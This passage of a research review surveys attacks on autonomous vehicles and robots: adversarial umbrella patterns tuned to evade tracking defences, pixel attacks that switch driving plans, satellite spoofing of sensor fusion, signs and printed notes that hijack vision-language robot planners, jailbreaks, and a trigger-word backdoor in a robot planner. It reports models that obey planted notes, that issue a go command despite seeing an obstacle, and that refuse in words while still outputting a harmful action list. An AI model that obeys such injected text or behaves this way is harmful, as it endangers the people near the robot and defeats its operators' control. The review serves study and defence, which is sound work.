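A sudden change in the box might expose the attack, and several published defences look for changes that a real object would not make. PercepGuard checks whether the box's shape and movement over the last ten frames fit a pedestrian. VOGUES runs an object detector and a posture-estimation program on the same images and compares their results with the tracker's. VisionGuard predicts the vehicle's own motion and raises an alarm if the actual motion differs from the prediction.

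Xie and colleagues then acted as adaptive attackers and designed patterns to pass these checks. Within each frame, the box keeps the proportions of a standing person, and the pattern also makes the detector report a person in the same place. Across frames, the box shrinks gradually, as it would for someone walking away, and the posture program keeps finding the posture the person held just before opening the umbrella. The table gives the average share of cases in which each defence raised an alarm.

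| Defence | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted pattern clearly defeats PercepGuard. The VOGUES result is more ambiguous, because the defence still raised an alarm about half the time. The researchers argue that a usable defence would have to tolerate ordinary umbrellas, which set off VOGUES more often than the attack did. Whether it would have to depends on how the drone responds to an alarm. A drone that films hikers could hold its distance whenever an umbrella opens, with little disruption. The researchers also had to convert VOGUES from tracking many objects to tracking one and retrain an unreleased component, so the original might perform differently.

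VisionGuard raised no alarm during the attack at any setting tried, including settings at which normal tracking did trigger it. But this test used only one simulated attack flight and one simulated normal flight, each about 130 frames long. The tests of the other two defences, PercepGuard and VOGUES, used recorded video. There, the extra constraints lowered the attack's score against MixFormer only a little, from 78.7% to 76.8% for PercepGuard and to 69.4% for VOGUES.

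PercepGuard and VOGUES rely on the camera that the umbrella has already fooled, and VisionGuard checks motion that the camera's output controls. A laser rangefinder should be harder to fool this way, because it would measure the true distance to the umbrella whatever pattern is on it. A stereo depth camera could also measure distance, but the projector attack that the 6-metre threshold comes from targets such cameras. Pulling the drone closer could therefore bring the stereo camera, which might have revealed the error, within the attacker's range.

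### Switching a car to a different path

FlyTrap changes a measurement that varies continuously, and the drone moves in proportion. Some driving planners instead respond to a small disturbance by abruptly changing their plan. These planners, which their designers call generative, choose from a fixed list of candidate paths. A network converts the camera images into an overhead map of features, one or more scoring networks use the map to score each candidate, and the planner selects the path with the highest score. The four planners in *Off the Rails* have no separate geometric or physical check on that choice. One of them, DiffusionDrive, refines and scores 20 candidates, while the other three, all versions of GTRS, choose from 4,096 to 16,384.

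Suppose that a path which brakes behind a lorry scores 4.1 and a path which continues at full speed scores 4.0. An attacker needs only to lower the braking path's score by 0.06 and raise the other's by the same amount. More generally, let m be the gap between the scores of a safe and a dangerous path. If a disturbance of size Δ in the feature map can move any score by at most LΔ, the planner cannot switch between them unless

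Δ > m/(2L)

*Off the Rails* says a disturbance of this size is enough to cause a switch, but the derivation shows only that a switch requires one at least this large. L limits how far the scores can move, but they may move less than that, or in directions that don't cause a switch. The claim that the margins are dangerously small therefore depends on the experiments.

The DERAIL attack changes the pixels of the front camera image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. An optimiser adjusts these changes to maximise a weighted sum of three properties of the planner's path: how far it continues straight ahead, how far it strays sideways, and how abruptly it slows. The optimiser needs no record of the correct route. Picking the top-scoring path is an all-or-nothing step that doesn't reveal which small pixel changes would help. During optimisation, the attack therefore replaces this step with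 an average of all the candidate paths, weighted towards the higher-scoring ones. The planner under test still selects a single path.

A successful attack replaces the selected path with another candidate, which may run into the vehicle ahead or off the side of the road. The study also tested an attack that disturbs the image features as much as possible, regardless of how this affects the path. These are the collision rates on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes.

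| Planner | No attack | Attack on image features | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

With the same limit on pixel changes, the attack on image features barely affected the collision rates of most of the planners. The direction of the disturbance evidently matters more than its size. Similarly, a few missing road boundaries beside the car matter more than many far away.

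GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also have scoring networks that predict collisions and departures from the road. These networks take their input from the same feature map, so an attack that corrupts the map can also corrupt the safety scores. GTRS-Dense had the lowest collision rate under attack, but a quarter of its scenes still ended in a collision.

Having several cameras did not protect the planners either. In a separate test, DERAIL altered only the left or only the right image, and DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 0.9% to about 41%, compared with 44% when it altered the front image. The planner combined the altered image with two intact ones, but the three cameras largely cover different parts of the scene, so the intact images contained little that could contradict the altered one.

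Changing pixels requires access to the camera feed. The physical version of the attack, a patch on the back of a nearby vehicle, was much weaker. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. The researchers simulated these patches and tested each one on the same recorded drive they had optimised it on, so a printed patch on another road would probably be less effective. Pixel changes designed for one family of planners also had almost no effect on the other.

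Simple image processing protected some planners more than others. Smoothing reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44% to 27%, but smoothing, colour changes and added noise did little for the GTRS planners. *Off the Rails* recommends a conventional check on geometry and motion between the scoring stage and the car's controls, but does not test one. NAVSIM simulates the car following a single planned path and does not generate new camera images as it moves, so the experiments do not show whether the planner would have recovered a moment later.

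### How a filter combines sensors

A rangefinder on the drone would provide a second measurement of the same quantity. Combining such measurements is called sensor fusion, and self-driving cars use it to find their position. Satellite navigation gives one position, and lidar gives another when software matches its scans to a stored map. The car can also predict its current position using inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

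The usual way to combine them is the Kalman filter, the method that object trackers also use. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, counted 18 papers on position fusion at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used it. The filter stores a position x and a variance P, which expresses how uncertain that position is. Each new measurement z arrives with its own variance R. In one dimension, the filter calculates a weight

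K = P/(P + R)

and moves its estimate to x + K(z − x). A measurement therefore has more influence when it is precise or when the filter's own estimate is uncertain. After the update, the filter's variance falls to (1 − K)P.

Before using a measurement, the filter usually tests whether it is plausible, by calculating

χ² = (z − x)²/(P + R)

It discards the measurement, or uses only part of it, if the result exceeds a limit such as 3.841. If the variances are right, genuine measurements exceed that limit about 5% of the time.

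Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane, and a false satellite signal places it 40 centimetres to the left, with a stated uncertainty of 10 centimetres. If the filter's own uncertainty is 5 centimetres, the test value is 1,600/125, or 12.8, and the filter rejects the signal. The largest offset that would pass is about 22 centimetres. The filter would give it a weight of only 0.2, which would move the estimate by about 4 centimetres, and the next lidar reading would pull the estimate back towards the car's true position.

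Now suppose the filter's uncertainty has grown to 20 centimetres, perhaps because the lidar scans match the map poorly in heavy rain. The test value for the same 40-centimetre offset is 1,600/500, or 3.2, so the filter accepts it. The weight is 0.8, and the estimate moves 32 centimetres to the left. The update reduces the filter's uncertainty to about 9 centimetres, even though the estimate is now wrong. If a correct lidar reading with an uncertainty of 5 centimetres arrives next, its test value is about 9.8, and the filter rejects it as an outlier.

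### Spoofed satellite signals

Shen and colleagues found this effect, which they call take-over, in the position filter of Baidu's Apollo. Their attacker drives behind the car and transmits false satellite signals strong enough for the car's receiver to lock onto. They first calculated how far spoofing could shift the car's estimated position at different moments in a recorded drive. Fusion prevented the attack at most moments. In 71% of cases, the largest possible shift was less than 50 centimetres, while pushing a car off the road needs more than 90 centimetres and pushing it into the opposite lane needs 2.4 metres.

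In a few cases, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. This happened when sensor noise and software inaccuracies had left the filter's estimate relatively uncertain. An attacker cannot create these vulnerable periods. In the researchers' attack, FusionRipper, the attacker therefore follows the car, probes until one appears, and then increases the false offset exponentially.

The car moves in the opposite direction to the error. If the estimate places the car a metre left of its true position, the controller steers a metre to the right to compensate. In the designs Shen and colleagues studied, the car relied on its estimated position and a map to stay on the road. It used its perception software only to find obstacles, so even perfect obstacle detection would not have kept it in its lane.

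On six recorded drives, FusionRipper succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to push the car off the road and at least 91.3% of attempts to push it into the wrong lane. Each attack had up to two minutes and used the best settings for that drive. With settings chosen beforehand, the success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. Replaying recorded data leaves out the car's response to the false position, but including its steering in a separate test changed the success rates by less than 4%.

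The attack also assumes that the attacker can track the car's position precisely in real time, and that the false signals appear as reliable as genuine ones. The second assumption matters because the filter weights each sensor by its reported uncertainty, so a false position with a small R gets as much weight as an accurate one. The study dates from 2020 and focused on one company's filter, so its success rates do not measure how vulnerable current cars are.

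### One object that deceives camera and lidar

FusionRipper falsifies one sensor and exploits a moment when the others are less reliable. An attacker can also deceive two sensors at once with a single object. A printed pattern is poorly suited to this, because lidar mainly measures where surfaces are. An object's shape works better because it determines both the pattern of distances that lidar records and the outline and shading in a camera image.

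In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues exploited the fact that camera and lidar readings both depend on an object's shape. They moved the corner points of a 3D computer model, generated the lidar points and camera images that the altered object would produce, and looked for shapes that the driving system failed to detect. The missed objects ultimately led to crashes, according to the summary of this work in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Comparing the camera with the lidar cannot expose such an object, because the system detects it with neither sensor.

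This is a propagating attack with a single entry point, even though two sensors carry the error. The shape is harder to design than a pattern meant only for a camera, because it has to cause errors in two different recognition models.

### What fusion prevents, and what it assumes

More recently, Tian and colleagues tested how well fusion protects against accidental faults, not attacks. They ran Apollo in a simulator and damaged its camera or lidar data in realistic ways. For each type of fault, they created 100 driving scenarios and searched for fault settings that caused a safety violation. Violations included collisions, obstructing other traffic, speeding, running red lights and failing to reach the destination. They counted a violation only if Apollo drove the same scenario without one when its data was undamaged. These are the averages for some of the faults over ten repetitions.

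| Fault | Violations, camera | Violations, lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Not tested |
| Blurred image | 25 | Not applicable |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Not applicable |
| Some laser beams lost | Not applicable | 60.8 |

Fusion compensated almost completely for a tilted or displaced camera and for mist on the lens, but only partly for faults that destroy the outlines of objects, such as a broken lens. Lidar faults were much more damaging. Apollo uses lidar directly to locate and avoid obstacles, while the camera mainly helps to classify them, so the lidar can make up for a misplaced camera but not vice versa. Because the researchers searched for harmful settings, the violation counts are not accident rates, but they reproduced more than 60% of the violations on a real vehicle running an educational version of Apollo.

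Another limit of fusion is that a car with several sensors may still depend on one of them for a particular decision. When a colour error in the camera gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red and stopped at the junction. With a yellowish tint, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through. Lidar does not record the colour of a traffic light, so it could not correct either mistake.

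When two sensors do measure the same thing, combining them helps less if they tend to fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time. But if half of each sensor's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, both will miss it at least 0.5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often.

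Two sensors can fail together without any attacker. Tian and colleagues note that bumpy roads can knock both out of position, sleet can cover them, and oncoming headlights can dazzle them. Engineers can use driving records to estimate how often these events occur. Those records are of little use for predicting deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose an object's shape, or when to transmit a signal, so that both sensors fail at once.

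## How do text and speech in the surroundings become robot actions?

The patterned umbrella and the false satellite signal both give a machine a wrong measurement. A robot that plans with a language model can also fail when its measurements are accurate. In the earlier example of physical prompt injection, the warehouse robot read the notice on the shelf correctly and then obeyed it.

### From a task to a motor command

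Suppose the warehouse robot's planner is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts images as well as text. An operator tells the robot to take a box to the packing station.

1. Speech software turns the sentence into text.
2. Another program adds standing instructions, such as safety rules and a list of the robot's skills, and attaches the latest camera image.
3. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, of the same kind that the model uses to represent words.
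4. The model processes the words and the image together and writes a plan in a fixed format, usually a list of skills to call.
5. An ordinary program reads the list and runs each skill. A skill is a ready-made routine, such as driving to a named aisle.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the model's part of this as

y = fₗ(fᵥ(I), fₜ(p))

Here p is the text prompt and I is the image. The functions fₜ and fᵥ convert them into numbers, and the language model fₗ produces the output y. If the image contains a notice, its words reach the language model through fᵥ(I) and can affect y just as the operator's words can. The formula has no term for who wrote the words. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's words, but training only makes it likely that the model will do so.

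Speech has the same weakness. A microphone picks up bystanders as well as the operator, and the transcript doesn't show who was speaking unless the designer adds a check. An attacker can also reach the prompt through messages from other robots, or through false range readings that software turns into text.

A robot can't ignore all text in its surroundings, because some of it has authority. A car must obey a stop sign, and it should obey a road worker who holds up a board. The model therefore has to distinguish legitimate signs from illegitimate ones, but a photograph often contains too little information for this.

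### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues, from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested how reliably a sign can redirect a vehicle. They call their attack CHAI, short for command hijacking against embodied AI, and they presented it in 2026 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. They attacked three systems that rely on a VLM:

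- A drone that must make an emergency landing asks the model which of two rooftops is safe. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded one.
- DriveLM, a driving agent, answers a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. The attacker wants a dangerous one, such as driving on while pedestrians cross.
- CloudTrack searches for a described object from a drone. A detector picks out candidate cars, and the VLM decides which one fits the description. The attacker labels an ordinary car as the police car the drone is looking for.

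The attack is black-box, except that the attacker knows the text prompt the system gives the model. That is a substantial assumption for a commercial product.

The researchers chose the signs in two stages. First, a second language model proposed short phrases, and the results of testing each phrase on the target model guided its next proposals. This produced a list of about ten candidates. An optimiser then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours by trying a batch, keeping the best performers and sampling more like them. If π stands for the wording and appearance of the sign, g(Iᵢ; π) for image i with the sign added, and yᵢ* for the answer the attacker wants, the search maximises

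Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ*]

This sum is the number of images on which the model gives the attacker's answer. It covers many images because an attacker doesn't know exactly where the camera will be. When the researchers optimised a landing sign for each image separately, it worked on 84% of those images but only 48% of new ones. A sign optimised over many images together worked on 73% of those images and 71% of new ones.

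The table shows the share of new images on which each model produced the attacker's answer. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5 8B is a smaller model that can run on a vehicle's own computer.

| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
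| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL often chose the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so on DriveLM the attack raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made that mistake without a sign but was more vulnerable when one was present, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition.

The wording mattered most, but appearance mattered too. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the best phrases succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% when the optimiser also chose the colours. A poorly chosen phrase with optimised colours succeeded only 6.3% of the time. The researchers do not yet know why colour has such a large effect when the text is legible either way. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) quotes one of them, Alvaro Cardenas, calling the model a black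 box that sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another.

The paper's introduction and the university's announcement give a success rate of up to 95.5% for CloudTrack, but the highest rate in the paper's result tables is 92.5%.

### From images to moving vehicles

Most of these results come from models' responses to still images. For the landing task, Burbano and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in AirSim, a drone simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone landed on the clear roof every time without a sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there declared it safe. The attack thus succeeded at the system level in simulation, but the runs repeated one flight path over one pair of roofs, so the result is weak evidence about other places.

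The hardware test used a small robotic car in a university corridor, with a second car blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o issued the command to go forward in 4.3% of cases. A printed sign on the blocking car raised this rate to 87.8%, and a sign beside the route raised it to 92.5%. For InternVL, the rates in the same order were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

The paper first defines success in this test as a collision, but its description of the evaluation mentions photographs taken from the robot's position under different lighting. The percentages therefore seem to be based on commands rather than crashes. For the comparison, the researchers removed the signs, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of having any sign there.

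The models' written explanations suggest that the words influenced their decisions. In one case, GPT-4o described the car in front, noted that driving forward could cause a collision, and then gave the order to go because the sign implied it was safe. A better object detector would not have helped, since the model had already found the obstacle.

CHAI's road sign is an order, while its roof sign is a false statement, as is the label on the car in the CloudTrack test. A rule about whose orders count would stop the road sign but not the false statements, because a robot that takes no orders from strangers may still accept what they write as true. To resist a false statement, the robot needs other evidence, such as the debris that the camera can see on the roof.

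Burbano and colleagues propose several defences but test none of them. Filters could remove text from the image or look for injected commands in the output. Further training could teach models to disregard text commands, and existing methods that guarantee resistance to small adversarial patches might extend to signs. When presenting the work, they said that filtering is difficult because agents need to read stop signs and not all legitimate signs stay in one place. Authentication works for a household with a known set of users but not for a public street. They conclude that the robot must decide whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission, but they do not yet give a method for doing this.

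### Printed notes beside a robot arm

Because CHAI uses an optimiser, its results don't show how well an ordinary note would work. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, tested 20 plainly worded, unoptimised notes.

The task was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into three coloured baskets, with fruit going into the blue one. A camera above the table photographed the scene, including a note below the baskets. Three models received the photograph and a command, and each returned an item, a basket and a list of steps. The robot arm did not carry out the plans, so the results cover only planning.

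The researchers combined three models, three table layouts, three commands and 21 notes, one of them a harmless greeting. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials, 270 of them with the greeting. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never changed the outcome to one an attacker wanted. Success depended heavily on the kind of note, as these averages over the three commands show.

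| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a place as the destination | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| States a different sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claims to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradicts the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |

A plain note that claimed authority was about as effective against GPT-4o as CHAI's optimised sign was in the landing task, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Labels had no effect in the sorting task, while a sign describing a roof as safe had a large effect in CHAI. One likely reason is that the sorting command already determined the basket, whereas the landing drone's prompt left the choice of roof to the model.

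A more detailed command isn't necessarily safer. Notes that stated a different sorting rule worked only when the operator had also stated a rule. Gemini's overall rate was 41.2% when the operator stated a rule and 21.3% when the operator just asked for a fruit in the blue basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

In some of the successful attacks, the models' choices also seem less foolish than they first appear. Several notes said the blue basket was out of use or unsafe. A human worker might stop and ask about such a note, but the models had to name one of three baskets, and the reply format had no place for a question. Part of the success rate may therefore reflect that format.

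The models mentioned the note in their stated reasoning in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the note and deferred to it, and that Qwen resisted mostly because it paid less attention to text rather than because it weighed instructions better. Their counts support only part of this. Qwen mentioned the note in roughly a quarter of its trials, compared with about half for Gemini. But Qwen also explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the attacks that failed against it, or about 345 trials, while only 90 attacks succeeded. So when its reasoning mentioned the note, Qwen complied about a fifth of the time, compared with nearly 60% for Gemini and more than 75% for GPT-4o.

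Three simple defences reduced the success rates.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Prompt says to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Same model checks the plan in a second call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software covers all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack but would also stop a robot from reading shelf numbers or medicine labels. The second call leaves the text visible, so the checking model sees the same note that misled the planner, and some notes misled both models. None of the notes was designed to defeat these defences, so the results don't measure how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

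### Refusing in words and refusing in action

In physical prompt injection, the operator is honest and a third party supplies the misleading words. Earlier work focused on attackers who instruct the robot directly using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training. *BadRobot* (2024) found that jailbreaks made for chatbots rarely worked on robots. Those that did usually produced harmful text but no movement, because a robot moves only if the output contains an action its software can run.

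Many robot planners produce both a spoken reply and a list of actions. The reply goes to a loudspeaker or a log, and the list goes to the controller. If the model generates a refusal but still fills in the list, an ordinary controller runs the list. *BadRobot* calls this safety misalignment, and the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes it as a verbal refusal accompanied by an executable harmful plan. Testing only the reply would therefore misclassify the robot as safe. To measure what the robot would do, *BadRobot* compiled 277 requests for harmful actions, ranging from physical injury to fraud and invasions of privacy.

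*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) automated the search for such prompts with a method called RoboPAIR. It adapts PAIR, a method for testing chatbots in which one language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model scores the answer from one (harmless) to ten (fully jailbroken). The first model then receives the score and tries again. In RoboPAIR, the answer also has to suit the robot's programming interface. According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, the method achieves high success rates but requires a lot of computing and considerable access to the target.

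More recent tests suggest that an attacker may not need a jailbreak. In September 2026, the company Robocurve simply asked models controlling a pair of robot arms to do five dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to stab a baby doll in all 20 trials, each time after a single call to the model, but never refused the other four tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never refused the doll task on safety grounds. Across the other four tasks, the two models attempted 158 of 160 trials.

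Fable completed 34 of its 80 attempts, and Astra completed 60 of its 97. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that the test used only one wording for each instruction. The doll task was also the only one with a human-like target and the only one whose instruction named a violent act, so it's unclear from the result which of the two made Fable refuse.

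### When the camera hides the danger

Robocurve's next test, RoboSpoof, examined whether models still refuse when they can't see the danger. The company announced it in November 2026 as late-breaking work for the robotics conference CoRL. According to Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), five models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google) controlled two robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. The models received five dangerous instructions, including stabbing a doll, pouring water into a toaster and mixing two hazardous chemicals.

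Each model did each task 12 times with clear images, 12 times with blurred images and 12 times with images that other software had altered to hide the danger. The altered images showed the doll as an apple, the toaster as a pot, and the chemicals with the labels of ordinary drinks. According to ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), the models attempted the dangerous action in 81 of 300 trials with clear images (27%), 263 of 300 with blurred images (88%) and 291 of 300 with altered images (97%).

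The 97% is the least surprising of these figures, because a model shown an apple and told to stab the object on the table has no reason to refuse. A person watching the same video would probably comply too. More safety training could not fix this, because the model responds correctly to the scene it receives. The robot would need evidence from outside the altered video.

The blurred images matter more, since they hide information without inventing a harmless object. A simple calculation gives an idea of their effect. Suppose the models always recognise the danger in clear images and never in altered ones, and suppose that a model which doesn't recognise the danger always behaves as it does with altered images. If r is the share of blurred trials in which a model recognises the danger, then

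0.27r + 0.97(1 − r) = 0.877, so r ≈ 0.13

On these assumptions, blurring removed the warning in about 87% of trials, and the models then went ahead when they could have stopped and asked for a clearer view. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse when it sees danger does not necessarily teach it to stop when it can't tell whether there is danger.

The test doesn't give a general rate at which robots do harm. The 300 trials for each kind of image come from 25 combinations of model and task, so they are less informative than 300 independent cases. The rate for clear images also depends strongly on the setup. In Robocurve's September test, Fable and Astra attempted 177 of 200 tasks with unaltered images, or 88.5%, compared with 27% in November. The company had changed some of the tasks and included more models, and Arab48 implies that the models had instructions not to do harm. The rise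 between clear and blurred images is stronger evidence than any single rate, because both kinds of image were tested with the same models and tasks.

Robocurve also has a commercial interest in the subject. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, that builds benchmarks for robots, and alarming results can increase demand for such benchmarks. However, it published the logs and videos of all 300 trials in the September test, so others can check that work.

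ASCII points out that the researchers supplied both the dangerous instruction and the altered video. An attacker who did the same would be making a simultaneous attack through both the task and the camera feed. Blurring needs less access, because a dirty lens could have a similar effect.

### A planner with a hidden trigger

The planners in these tests were ordinary models, and the attacker changed only their inputs. *MuTRAP* (2025) instead plants a backdoor in the planner. An attacker trains a small addition to a language model, rather than the whole model, so that certain trigger words in a command cause a harmful plan. Without those words, the planner still completes its tasks at a high rate, so a normal performance test would probably not reveal the backdoor.

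In a demonstration by a Binghamton University team, someone asked a robot to cut an apple and included a trigger word in the command. The robot cut a model hand instead, according to Head Topics' *Researchers Warn AI Hacked Robots Can Attack Users, Develop Defense*. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports that researchers presented this work at the robotics conference IROS 2026. The threat is plausible because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one that a third party has modified. The attack takes more than one step, because the attacker must also get a trigger word into a command.

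Researchers at Binghamton also built a defence, *PROTEA* (2026), which uses a second language model to judge the planner's output. PROTEA first reduces the description of the surroundings to the objects that matter and stores it in a memory. For each step of the plan, the judge classifies the proposed action as malicious or not, based on the current state of the surroundings and the steps already taken. If the action is judged malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, another call to a language model predicts how the action will change the surroundings and updates the memory.

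The memory is meant to catch plans whose steps are harmless individually but harmful together. In one example, a robot puts someone's essential medicine into a cardboard box and is later told to throw the box away. Judged alone, the second instruction looks like taking out rubbish, but PROTEA's record shows that the medicine is still in the box. The researchers measured each part's contribution on HarmPlan, their own collection of harmless and malicious plans. They compared the full system with a version that judges the whole plan at once and one that also omits object selection.

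One of the researchers, Shiqi Zhang, calls the defence "reasonably accurate", but checking every step demands a very low rate of false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will stop

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of harmless ten-step plans. A household robot that carried out 50 such plans a day would stop without good reason about five times a day, and its owner might soon turn the judge off.

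PROTEA's judge also depends on the scene description. If altered images have made the robot record a doll as an apple, the judge will not flag a plan to cut it. The predicted changes can also be wrong. If the robot drops the medicine beside the box, the memory will still list it as inside until a new observation corrects the record.

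## What changes when one model turns images and words directly into movements?

When a note on the table misled a language-model planner, the plan named the wrong basket and the model's stated reasoning almost always mentioned the note. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into movements, usually produces no written plan or reasoning.

### From pixels to a chunk of movements

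Suppose a robot arm has to put a black bowl on a plate. *Phantom Menace*, a study by Lu, Chen and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes the usual design.

1. As in a vision-language planner, encoders turn the images and the instruction into lists of numbers, one for each small square of an image and one for each word.
2. A language model processes these lists together and produces action tokens, internal codes that stand for movements.
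3. An action decoder converts the tokens into commands. One command for an arm is usually seven numbers: three change the gripper's position, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it.

Models differ most in the last step. OpenVLA, an open-source model, divides the range of each number into small intervals and picks one interval at a time, much as a chatbot picks words. Others, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, compute a sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, from one set of images. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 100 movements as a typical length. Chunks make the motion smoother and let the robot run its large, slow model less often.

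Without an "aisle clear" record, a separate program can check only the seven numbers, and it can't tell from them which object the arm is reaching for or why. It also can't tell from the numbers alone whether the movement is safe because, as Ma and colleagues point out, identical actions can have drastically different results in different physical states. Lowering the gripper by three centimetres is harmless over an empty table, but it may break a glass if one is standing there.

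### Attacks on words, images and the match between them

To carry out the bowl task, a VLA has to connect the word "bowl" with the squares of the image that show one. Cross-modal misalignment is a disturbance of these connections between words and image. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, measure it as

L = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ′)|

Here pᵢ is the list of numbers for image square i, wⱼ is the list for word j, and primes mark the lists after the attack. There are N squares and M words. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists match well, so L is the average change in how well each word matches each square. The attack alters the image and the instruction together to maximize L.

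This is one part of VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks tested on a single model, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO. LIBERO simulates a robot arm moving household objects. Its four groups of tasks test spatial relations (Spatial), object recognition (Object), different goals in the same scene (Goal) and long sequences of steps (Long). Each task had five trials, and the table gives the average failure rates.

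| Attack | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Calculated changes to the wording (five versions) | 39.9–79.2% |
| Text added before or after the instruction (three versions) | 40.5–82.3% |
| Noise in the image (six kinds) | 48.5–84.9% |
| Patch that resembles an object in the scene | 75.4% |
| Patch on the robot arm | 100% |
| Image and words altered together (four versions) | 95.6–100% |

The combined attacks caused more failures than any attack on the words alone. But the arm patch alone already made every trial fail, so no combination could do better. Nor do the figures show that the two kinds of corruption reinforce each other. If the most effective calculated wording and the object patch worked independently, using both would cause failure in

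1 − (1 − 0.792)(1 − 0.754) ≈ 94.9%

of trials, which is close to what the combined attacks achieved. To find a real interaction, one would have to test the same change of wording and the same change of image separately and then together.

The combined results also call for caution because they are reported as pairs of different task groups, which suggests that the instruction came from one group and the scene from another. If so, the scene may have had no bowl for the robot to pick up. Yan and colleagues also attribute every failure to the attack and report no failure rate for unaltered tasks. The OpenVLA model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned failed 23.5% of LIBERO tasks, and 46.3% of the long ones, without any attack. Ordinary failures may therefore account for much of the lower figures in the table.

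Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the match between words and image is "sufficient and necessary" to make the robot fail. Their results could support "sufficient", but they didn't test whether attacks that leave the match intact always fail, as "necessary" requires.

### Lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference

VLA-Fool alters digital images and text. Lu and colleagues instead interfered with the sensors, as an attacker in the same room might, and assumed no knowledge of the model. Six of their attacks target cameras:

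- A strong laser saturates the image sensor.
- A projector adds a false picture to the scene.
- A flickering laser adds coloured stripes.
- Electromagnetic interference adds coloured strips to the image.
- Another form of interference joins parts of different frames.
- Ultrasound disturbs the motion sensor used for image stabilisation, which blurs the picture.

Two more attacks target the microphone. One uses inaudible ultrasound to drown out the operator, and the other uses ultrasound or a laser to inject a spoken order to abandon the task and keep still.

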